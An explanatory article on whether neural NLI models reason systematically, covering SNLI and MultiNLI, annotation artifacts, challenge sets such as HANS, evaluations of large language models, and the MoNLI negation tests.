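# Natural language inference benchmarks as tests of whether neural models reason systematically

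## What natural language inference is, and what systematic reasoning would mean

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Computational linguists have worked on the task since the early 2000s, long calling it "recognizing textual entailment", and it became a standard test of how well neural networks handle meaning. Some inferences follow exact logical rules, so we can ask whether a network that scores well applies those rules or reaches the same labels some other way.

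### The task and its two main corpora

Two large collections of sentence pairs supply most of the training data. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented the older one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI holds 570,152 pairs. Datasets from the earlier textual entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network on.

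The premises in SNLI are photo captions from an existing collection, Flickr30k. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each, one per label. The instructions illustrated the labels with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- Entailment (definitely true of the photo): "There are animals outdoors."
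- Neutral (possibly true of it): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false of it): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. But assuming that any two sentences describe the same event leads to silly results. Bowman and colleagues point out that a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. SNLI mostly avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair describe the same unseen photo.

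Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) because captions are a narrow kind of English, short and concrete, that seldom involves time, belief or possibility. Its 433,000 pairs were collected in much the same way, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and the 9/11 Commission's report. Only five genres appear in the training set, but the test data cover all ten, so researchers can compare accuracy on familiar genres (the "matched" set) with accuracy on unfamiliar ones ("mismatched").

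Neither corpus uses a strict definition of logical consequence. The SNLI instructions told workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, and people differ in what they read into a sentence. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a *fairy* costume holding one. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. An exact rule can therefore govern only part of this task, and testing whether a network follows a rule requires pairs whose labels don't depend on who reads them.

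### Systematicity, and degrees of it

A system that can handle some combinations of known parts and also the related combinations is usually called systematic. The term "systematicity" goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which attacked connectionism, the programme of modeling the mind as a network of simple connected units. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They contrasted native speakers, who never have such gaps, with someone who learns a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

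Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by the fact that sentences have parts that can trade places. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and "loves" is a verb that takes an object, then a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John". They also assume that each word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, which they call compositionality. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from the systematicity of thought that mental representations have the same kind of internal structure as sentences, and that the mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level that matters to psychology. It is still disputed whether modern networks meet this challenge; Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*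 that they do not.

In the 1988 paper, systematicity applies to how words combine, not to vocabulary. People learn words one at a time, and someone can know "cat" without ever having heard of a deciduous conifer. This distinction matters for NLI because a network that lacks the fact that elms are trees is only missing a piece of vocabulary knowledge. It would be unsystematic if it could use that fact in some sentences but not in others with the same structure.

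High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model reasons systematically. One of the baseline models in the MultiNLI paper represents a sentence as the sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for its words. Word order doesn't affect a sum, so the model cannot distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", which is Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example. Yet Williams and colleagues report that it labels 80.6% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%.

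Success on new sentences is better evidence, but it depends on how new they are. Several connectionists answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with networks that coped with sentences absent from their training data. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, replied by distinguishing three degrees of the property:

- *Weak systematicity* is the ability to handle new sentences when every word has already occurred, during training, in each position it occupies in the test. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, give the example of a system that has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and then meets "Mary loves John".
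- *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences inside other sentences, still with familiar words in familiar positions. Such a system can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if it has met "Tom" as an object in some simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom".
- *Strong systematicity* is the ability to handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. Hadley's case is a child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" and soon afterwards announces that this otter is chasing the other one. She has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

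Under Hadley's 1992 definition, a system can be strongly systematic without handling embedded clauses. Vegner and colleagues follow his 1994 version and include embedded clauses.

One of the experiments Hadley criticized shows why the distinction matters. St. John and McClelland trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences that a small grammar allowed, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. There were ten nouns, so each noun filled a given slot in about 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For the network never to have met some noun in some slot, all 200 of those sentences would have had to be among the 250 set aside. That essentially doesn't happen with a random selection, as Hadley took this one to be, so the experiment can have shown weak systematicity at most. The same limit applies to any benchmark whose test set is a random sample of the same data as its training set. A *systematic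 generalization task* avoids the problem by deliberately withholding chosen combinations of parts from training.

### Why "not" makes a good test

NLI lends itself to tests of this kind because a few of its rules are short and exact, and negation supplies the simplest of them. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, illustrate it with two verbs: "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Written out as NLI pairs, the pattern looks like this:

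| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The girl is dancing. | The girl is moving. | entailment |
| The girl is moving. | The girl is dancing. | neutral |
| The girl is not dancing. | The girl is not moving. | neutral |
| The girl is not moving. | The girl is not dancing. | entailment |

Logicians call this property of a context its *monotonicity*. Let A ⊑ B mean "A entails B", and let C[A] be a sentence with A in a certain slot. The slot is *upward monotone* if it preserves the direction of entailment, so that A ⊑ B gives C[A] ⊑ C[B], and *downward monotone* if it reverses the direction, so that A ⊑ B gives C[B] ⊑ C[A]. The slot in "The girl is ___" is upward, and the one in "The girl is not ___" is downward. Two reversals cancel, so "It is false that the girl is not dancing" entails "It is false that the girl is not moving". "Every" also reverses entailment for the noun next to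 it ("every animal moved" entails "every dog moved"), but the verb phrase is upward ("every dog danced" entails "every dog moved").

Reasoning in this style belongs to *natural logic*, a family of methods that work directly on sentences. The more familiar approach translates each sentence into a formula and then looks for a proof. Natural logic instead compares the words that differ between premise and hypothesis, then uses the surrounding words to determine how the relation between those words carries over to the full sentences. Fuller versions track seven relations between expressions, but entailment and its reverse are enough for the dancing girl example.

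The negation rule suits experiments because it depends on two things that can vary independently: the relation between two words and the presence or absence of "not". An experimenter can therefore train a model on a word pair in sentences without "not", and on "not" with other word pairs, then test it on the two together for the first time. The correct label is also not in dispute, unlike the one for the woman with the umbrella. Williams and colleagues had recommended NLI in general, arguing that it requires little of a system beyond a good representation of what sentences mean. For these pairs, an experimenter can state what the system must represent in a line or two.

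### A rule and a table that agree

Suppose a network correctly labels all four pairs in the table, along with thousands like them. It might be applying the rule by working out how the two words are related, reversing the relation if "not" applies to them, and giving the result. Or it might have memorized the label for each pair of words in each order, with and without "not".

The memorized version needs four entries per word pair, while the rule needs one fact per word pair and one fact about "not". Both give the same answers on every word pair in the training data, so more testing on those pairs can't distinguish them. A word pair that the network has seen only in sentences without "not" can, because the rule still gives an answer when "not" is added and the memorized list has no entry for that case. Geiger and colleagues describe a memorizing learner of this kind to explain why a random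 split of the data is too easy a test.

A shortcut is a procedure that gives the right answers on the available examples without using the general rule. Memorizing is one kind. Another is to ignore "not" and use only the other words. A network that did this would still be right on every example without a negation, and its overall score would barely drop if the test set had few negated pairs.

Vegner and colleagues use two terms to describe this gap. *Behavioral systematicity* means giving right answers on new combinations. *Representational systematicity* means having reusable internal parts that stand for the components of a sentence, and operations that combine them. They complain that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, while most benchmarks built in its name measure behavior. Psychologists learned to be wary of inferring representations from behavior. Some animals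 passed a test that seemed to require the concepts "same" and "different", choosing a pair of matching shapes after seeing another matching pair. Later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without reasoning about relations.

A low score doesn't always show that a model fails to reason systematically, either. COGS is a benchmark that requires a model to turn English sentences into logical formulas, and models did badly on its unfamiliar sentence structures. A revised version removed some irrelevant symbols from the formulas and numbered the variables differently, among other changes, but kept the meanings the same. The same models then did much better, so some of the original failures were evidently due to how the formulas were written.

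Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with an extreme case, an imaginary language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it is as a list of four items. A mind with that list behaves perfectly systematically, since it has every sentence the parts allow. But the list doesn't explain why it is complete. It could as easily have had three items, whereas a grammar that combines two names with one relation yields all four. For a language this small, the grammar and the list produce the same output. Their behavior starts to differ only when there are more combinations than the training data cover, and how clearly it differs depends on which combinations the experimenter held back.

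### The models, in outline

Looking for a rule inside a network requires a rough idea of what the network contains. This research features BERT most, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies today's large language models.

BERT splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For an NLI pair, the input is a single sequence: a special marker called CLS (for "classification"), the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. BERT first turns each token into a vector. The standard smaller version of BERT has 12 *layers*, and each layer computes a new vector for every position using the vectors at all positions in the layer below. These vectors form a grid with 12 rows and one column per token. By the upper rows, the vector in the column for "dancing" can carry information about a "not"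 just before it, or about a word in the other sentence.

A small classifier computes a score for each label from the vector at the top of the CLS column. The CLS token is the same in every input and has no meaning of its own, so anything in its vector that helps determine the label must have come from the other tokens at some layer. In principle, one can ask where in the grid the relation between "dance" and "move" appears, where the model combines it with the negation, and by which row the label is settled.

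The numbers that determine these computations, the *weights*, come from two rounds of training. In *pretraining*, BERT learns to fill in hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text and to judge whether one passage follows another. In *fine-tuning*, researchers train it further on labeled examples of one task, such as those in SNLI. BERT may therefore already encode, in some form, facts about words before fine-tuning, such as that dancing is a way of moving.

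Researchers usually test large language models on the same task without fine-tuning them. They write a *prompt*, a text containing the premise, the hypothesis and a question about how they relate, sometimes preceded by a few solved examples, and take the label from the model's continuation. They still use the old corpora for this. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of what NLI can still reveal about large language models, includes the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI. With this method, researchers lose control over the training data. Applying Hadley's levels requires knowing which words appeared in which positions in a system's training data, and outsiders seldom know this about a model pretrained on a vast body of text. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

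### What a system computes, and how

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The *computational* level describes the function the system computes, meaning which output goes with which input, and the purpose of computing it. The *algorithmic* level describes the steps and internal representations the system uses to get from input to output. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

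The negation rule and the memorized list are different algorithms, but they compute the same function over the word pairs on the list. The rule could run as four lines of code or, conceivably, in the weights of BERT. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a system of structured symbols, and objected only to the idea that networks offer a rival theory of thought. On their view, a BERT that followed the negation rule would be one more implementation of it.

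Geiger and colleagues sort the methods for studying NLI models by Marr's distinction between the function a system computes and the algorithm it uses. Tests on new sentences, including those that withhold combinations from training, provide evidence about the function. To learn about the algorithm, researchers have to examine the vectors inside the network, or alter them during a computation and see how this affects the label. Geiger and colleagues don't think even a hard generalization test makes examining the network's internals unnecessary, because no formal result connects a model's success on such a test with any particular structure inside it.

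## What scores on standard benchmarks show, and the shortcuts behind them

Researchers usually train an NLI model on one part of SNLI or MultiNLI and test it on another part of the same corpus. By 2018 the best models got between 85% and 89% of SNLI's test pairs right. But the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, so any habit they had turns up in both. If workers often used the word "not" when they had to write a contradiction, a model could raise its test score by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

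### Guessing the label without the premise

A simple way to look for such habits is to hide the premise. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label (the *majority baseline*). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) ran this test with an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighboring words in a sentence. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) took a neural network that had done well on SNLI and removed its access to the premise.

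| Evaluation set | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

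In SNLI, some words occurred with a particular label more often than they would by chance. "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were associated with entailment, "tall" and "sad" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. These patterns probably come from how people wrote the sentences. Someone who must write a sentence that is certainly true of a dog can call it an animal, and adding a detail like "sad" gives a sentence that might be true. Since photo captions mostly describe people doing things, saying that they are sleeping is a quick way to write something false. Many of the photos show dogs, so writers probably used "cat" to contradict those captions. In the sample that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction.

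Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and two of the five strongest cues for entailment express an idea from that sentence. The sample neutral sentence ended with "to catch a stick", and purpose phrases became a cue for neutral hypotheses. Length is also a cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, perhaps because workers added information to write neutral sentences and removed it to write entailed ones.

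Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artifacts*. The problem is that certain words occur disproportionately with one label, even though this doesn't make any single label wrong (dogs are animals). Deleting examples doesn't easily fix this. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue that the label isn't contradiction.

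Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The gains relative to the baseline were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. But the classifier also scored 86.6% on a dataset generated automatically from annotations about the participants in events, where the baseline was 65.4% and the best published result was 80.6%. Its hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which people can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of cue. Knowing that campaigns have no feelings is a reasonable part of understanding language, though using this knowledge is still not inference from a premise.

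These experiments show which cues a model could exploit. To estimate how much full NLI models depend on them, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. The best of three models they retrained scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that such models rely heavily on these cues. The gap suggests this, but the model must also have been using something else, because it got most of the hard pairs right, and a model that used only the same cues as the classifier would get them wrong.

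Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on three NLI datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on another model's hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns.

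### Test sets built to defeat shortcuts

Another approach is to write a *challenge test set*, a collection of new pairs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Three early sets, from 2018 and 2019, tested models that newer systems have since replaced, but they still influence how people argue about whether neural models reason systematically.

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built a test set by changing a single word or short phrase in SNLI premises. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" to make a hypothesis. The pair counts as a contradiction if both sentences describe the same scene. All the new words occur in SNLI's training set. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people get 94.1% of these pairs right, compared with 87.7%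 for SNLI's own test set, so the new pairs should be easier.

ESIM, a recurrent network that matches up words across the two sentences, scored 87.9% on SNLI but 65.6% on these pairs, and two other models' scores fell by more. ESIM was right on 96.1% of the pairs that swapped one color for another, 25.4% of those that swapped countries and 3.3% of those that swapped planets. KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives word relations from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, scored 83.5% on the same pairs.

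The overall scores can mislead because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would get 87% and beat every system in the study, and Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main evaluation. Scores by category are more useful. ESIM labeled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly, better than a baseline that looked the words up in WordNet. This is probably because the models answer "entailment" when two sentences are nearly identical, even if they have not learned what the differing words mean.

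For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read through a strong model's errors on MultiNLI, sorted them by apparent cause, and wrote programs to generate thousands of sentence pairs for each cause. Some of these "stress tests" require a particular skill, such as recognizing that "I love the Cinderella story" contradicts "I hate the Cinderella story". The best of six models got 36.4% of the antonym pairs right on the matched data, where random guessing gives 33%. On questions about quantities, no model did better than random guessing.

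Other stress tests add a distraction that can't affect the answer. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis cut the strongest model's accuracy on matched data from 74.2% to 47.2%, and adding "and false is not true" cut it to 39.5%. Naik and colleagues found that in the second test, named after negation, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, apparently because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. False contradictions did not rise, so the models don't seem to have taken "not" as a sign of contradiction. The drop in accuracy on the negation test was therefore mostly due to lower word overlap.

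### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested directly whether models rely on word overlap. Their dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules of thumb that a model might pick up from MultiNLI. Each rule is a special case of the one above it in the table. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. They trained a BERT model that scored 84% on MultiNLI.

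| Heuristic | Example where it fails | BERT when the heuristic is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| *Subsequence*: it entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
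| *Constituent*: it entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Accuracy far below 50% is more informative than accuracy near 50%, because random guessing would give about 50%, whereas BERT was consistently wrong in the direction the heuristics predict. BERT never gave the right answer when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". This is the same swap as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example about John and the girl, presented as an NLI item.

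People don't make this pattern of errors. Mechanical Turk workers labeled 76% of a sample from HANS correctly, well below their usual score on MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

MultiNLI's training data favors these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

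A result from one fine-tuned copy of BERT may not hold for another. In a follow-up study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On MultiNLI's held-out development set, all the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. For swapped subjects and objects, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

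So the run in the original HANS paper, which scored 0%, was at one end of a wide range, and testing one trained model isn't enough to establish what an architecture can learn from a dataset. The benchmark scores didn't help identify the better runs either. But even the best run scored only 14% on the pairs where the subsequence heuristic misleads.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on these same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lie in a separate "basin" from the runs that failed. A basin is a region of weight settings where the training error is low. The two groups seem to have reached different solutions that perform equally well on MultiNLI.

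### Missing data or inability to learn?

The main objection is that all of these failures may come from the training data. If almost nothing in MultiNLI penalizes the overlap heuristic, then a model that adopts it has learned from the data it was given, and its score on HANS is weak evidence of whether it could have learned better. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen largely agree. They point out that BERT does well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information but lacked any sign that this information mattered for entailment.

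Their design rules out some simpler explanations for the errors. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction, so unfamiliar verbs can't explain the errors. They also chose nouns and verbs that go together in any arrangement, so no hypothesis is implausible in itself. To test the larger objection, they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, without reusing any sentences from HANS. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories.

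That result is compatible with BERT having memorized the 30 sentence templates from which HANS is built. So McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 types and then testing on those six. Some of BERT's results were:

| Type left out of training | Correct answer | Trained on MultiNLI alone | With the other HANS types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
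| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" → "The judges saw the athlete" | entailed | 98% | 20% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | not entailed | 25% | 97% |
| "The tourists by the actor called the authors" → "The tourists called the authors" | entailed | 100% | 100% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | entailed | 100% | 0% |

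The success in the first row came with new errors. In the same experiment, BERT began to label most of the relative clause sentences as non-entailment, though it had nearly always labeled them correctly before. It may have partly replaced the shortcut "overlap means entailment" with "an unfamiliar structure means non-entailment". The passive sentences also suggest a shortcut, because the training data still contained passives that were not entailed, and BERT apparently learned to treat all passives that way. The sentences with "behind the manager" and "by the actor" are better evidence of real learning, because BERT handled both labels correctly without training on either type of sentence.

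Retraining also helped on comparative sentences from another dataset, which share no vocabulary or structure with HANS. On short non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Naik and colleagues saw less transfer when they retrained two models on pairs ending in "and false is not true". One model's accuracy on pairs with that ending rose only from 39.5% to 49.3%, and its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%. The other model's accuracy on pairs with that ending rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the ending was "green is not red".

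Glockner and colleagues grouped test pairs by how many contradictions in the training data had one of the two swapped words in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. ESIM was right on 40.2% of the pairs with no such examples, 70.6% with one to four, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. This supports the objection that a model that can't tell Mars from Venus has a gap in its vocabulary. KIM's much higher score supports it too, since KIM differs from ESIM mainly in being given information about how words are related.

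Hypothesis-only experiments measure the dataset, so they don't bear on the objection. Answering it properly requires a systematic generalization task whose training data contain enough evidence for the rule. Researchers have tried this for negation with the MoNLI dataset and for quantifiers with MQNLI.

### Large language models on the same benchmarks

Large language models are trained on much of the web and may have seen the test itself, whereas the worry with BERT was that training had shown it too little. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7 but no GPT-6, Claude or Gemini model. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI. They also used ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a 2020 dataset whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models,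 which leaves less room for the usual cues.

Their main experiment deletes every noun from both sentences. The "kept" columns below give the share of above-chance performance that survives,

R = 100 · (s_without − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_without and s_clean are the accuracies without nouns and on the original text, and c is the accuracy of random guessing, one third.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
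|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 (400 items per task) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

On MultiNLI, recent language models without fine-tuning score about the same as the much smaller RoBERTa, or worse. On ANLI, several of them score far higher than RoBERTa, although the RoBERTa tested there was a larger version trained on ANLI.

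One reason MultiNLI scores stall below 90% is that the answer key is partly a matter of opinion. In one of the 526 pairs that all 100 of McCoy's BERT models got wrong, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. The hypothesis adds "said the report", and the official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. *Lost in Inference* found that few of the language models' "incorrect" answers are really incorrect and that most concern pairs on which people may also disagree, a finding that *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) supports. Some researchers now use the range of people's answers instead of a single label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), on training language models with ambiguous labels, uses ChaosNLI, a selection of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with labels from 100 people for each pair. Models don't reproduce this range of opinion well. *Math Natural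 Language Inference* found that their answers on mathematical sentences vary less than people's do.

The prompt format can also distort benchmark scores. With nouns removed from the MultiNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Its raw accuracy suggests that it kept 22% of its above-chance performance, but subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest raises this to 49%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made this correction wherever they had access to the answer scores.

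A search of public pretraining data found little sign that models do well on MultiNLI without its nouns because they have seen the pairs before, though the benchmark is old and easy to find online. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of the OLMo models' pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found premises from 21% of the MultiNLI pairs and from over 70% of the pairs in ANLI's first two rounds, which draw on Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either benchmark turned up only 1% to 4% of the time. Exposure was therefore greater for ANLI, where models lose more accuracy when the nouns are removed. Within each benchmark, accuracy held up no better on pairs whose premises were found than on the rest. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and nobody outside the companies can run it for GPT-4o or Grok.

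New test pairs avoid this limitation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, and so no "not", "no" or "never", all seven models tested kept less on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Memorization can't explain this, because none of the models could have been trained on the pairs. The models evidently use the cues when other information is missing.

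However, all eight models labeled 93% to 98% of the cue-avoiding pairs correctly when the text was intact, so they don't need the cues. These pairs are easy, since the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most were checked by a single volunteer. Hypotheses written by language models also have patterns of their own, so calling the pairs "cue-free" may be an overstatement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that these models can do NLI *only* by using shortcuts.

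A model can also answer correctly because it has already learned that the hypothesis is true. Poliak and colleagues cite an old proposal by Glickman and Dagan that would exclude such cases by definition, since a premise would entail a hypothesis only if it made the hypothesis more probable. Under this definition, a sentence about bread would not entail "Paris is the capital of France." Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets, so there were no obvious cues. Yet without the passages, the six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the medical facts. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model labels a known fact "entailed"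 when the passage doesn't support it. Measuring that requires pairs in which the correct answer differs from the one background knowledge suggests.

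## Tests of negation and monotonicity

Geiger and colleagues built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs, to test the negation rule. They first tested models that had never trained on it, then trained those models on part of it to see whether the models could extend the rule to new words.

### The construction of MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues made the pairs by hand from random sentences in SNLI's training data. They picked a noun in each sentence and looked for replacements in WordNet, which lists more general words (*hypernyms*) and more specific ones (*hyponyms*). They kept a replacement only if it also occurred in SNLI's training data and left the sentence natural and grammatical. Each replacement gave two pairs, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with it as the hypothesis.

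One example replaces "plants" with "flowers" in the sentence "The three children are not holding plants". The original sentence entails the edited one, because children who are holding no plants are holding no flowers either. The reverse pair is neutral, because children without flowers could still be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels.

In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applies to the replaced noun. In the other 1,476, nothing reverses entailment at that point in the sentence. Each replacement gives one entailment pair and one neutral pair, so a model can't gain by favoring one of these labels. Glockner and colleagues had also edited single words in SNLI sentences, but they concentrated on synonyms and mutually exclusive words, and those replacements don't test the negation rule.

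### Models trained only on SNLI

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. CBOW ("continuous bag of words"), a baseline from the MultiNLI paper, adds up word vectors and so ignores word order. BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The other two are ESIM and BERT.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
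| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT's score of 2.2% is far below 50%, which suggests, as on HANS, that it followed a consistent wrong rule rather than guessing. Most likely, it ignored "not". A model that treats "not holding plants" like "holding plants" gets a negated pair wrong whenever it correctly identifies how the nouns are related. Since BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not", ignoring the negation should give it about 6% on the others, close to its actual score. This explanation fits ESIM less well, because ignoring "not" would give it about 13%, not 39.4%. Answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears could also produce a score near zero, since SNLI has this third label and MoNLI never uses it.

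BERT may still be able to learn the rule. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so a model can ignore the rule with almost no loss of accuracy. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, roughly 4% of the corpus, but when Geiger and colleagues retrained the models on both corpora together, the results were almost the same.

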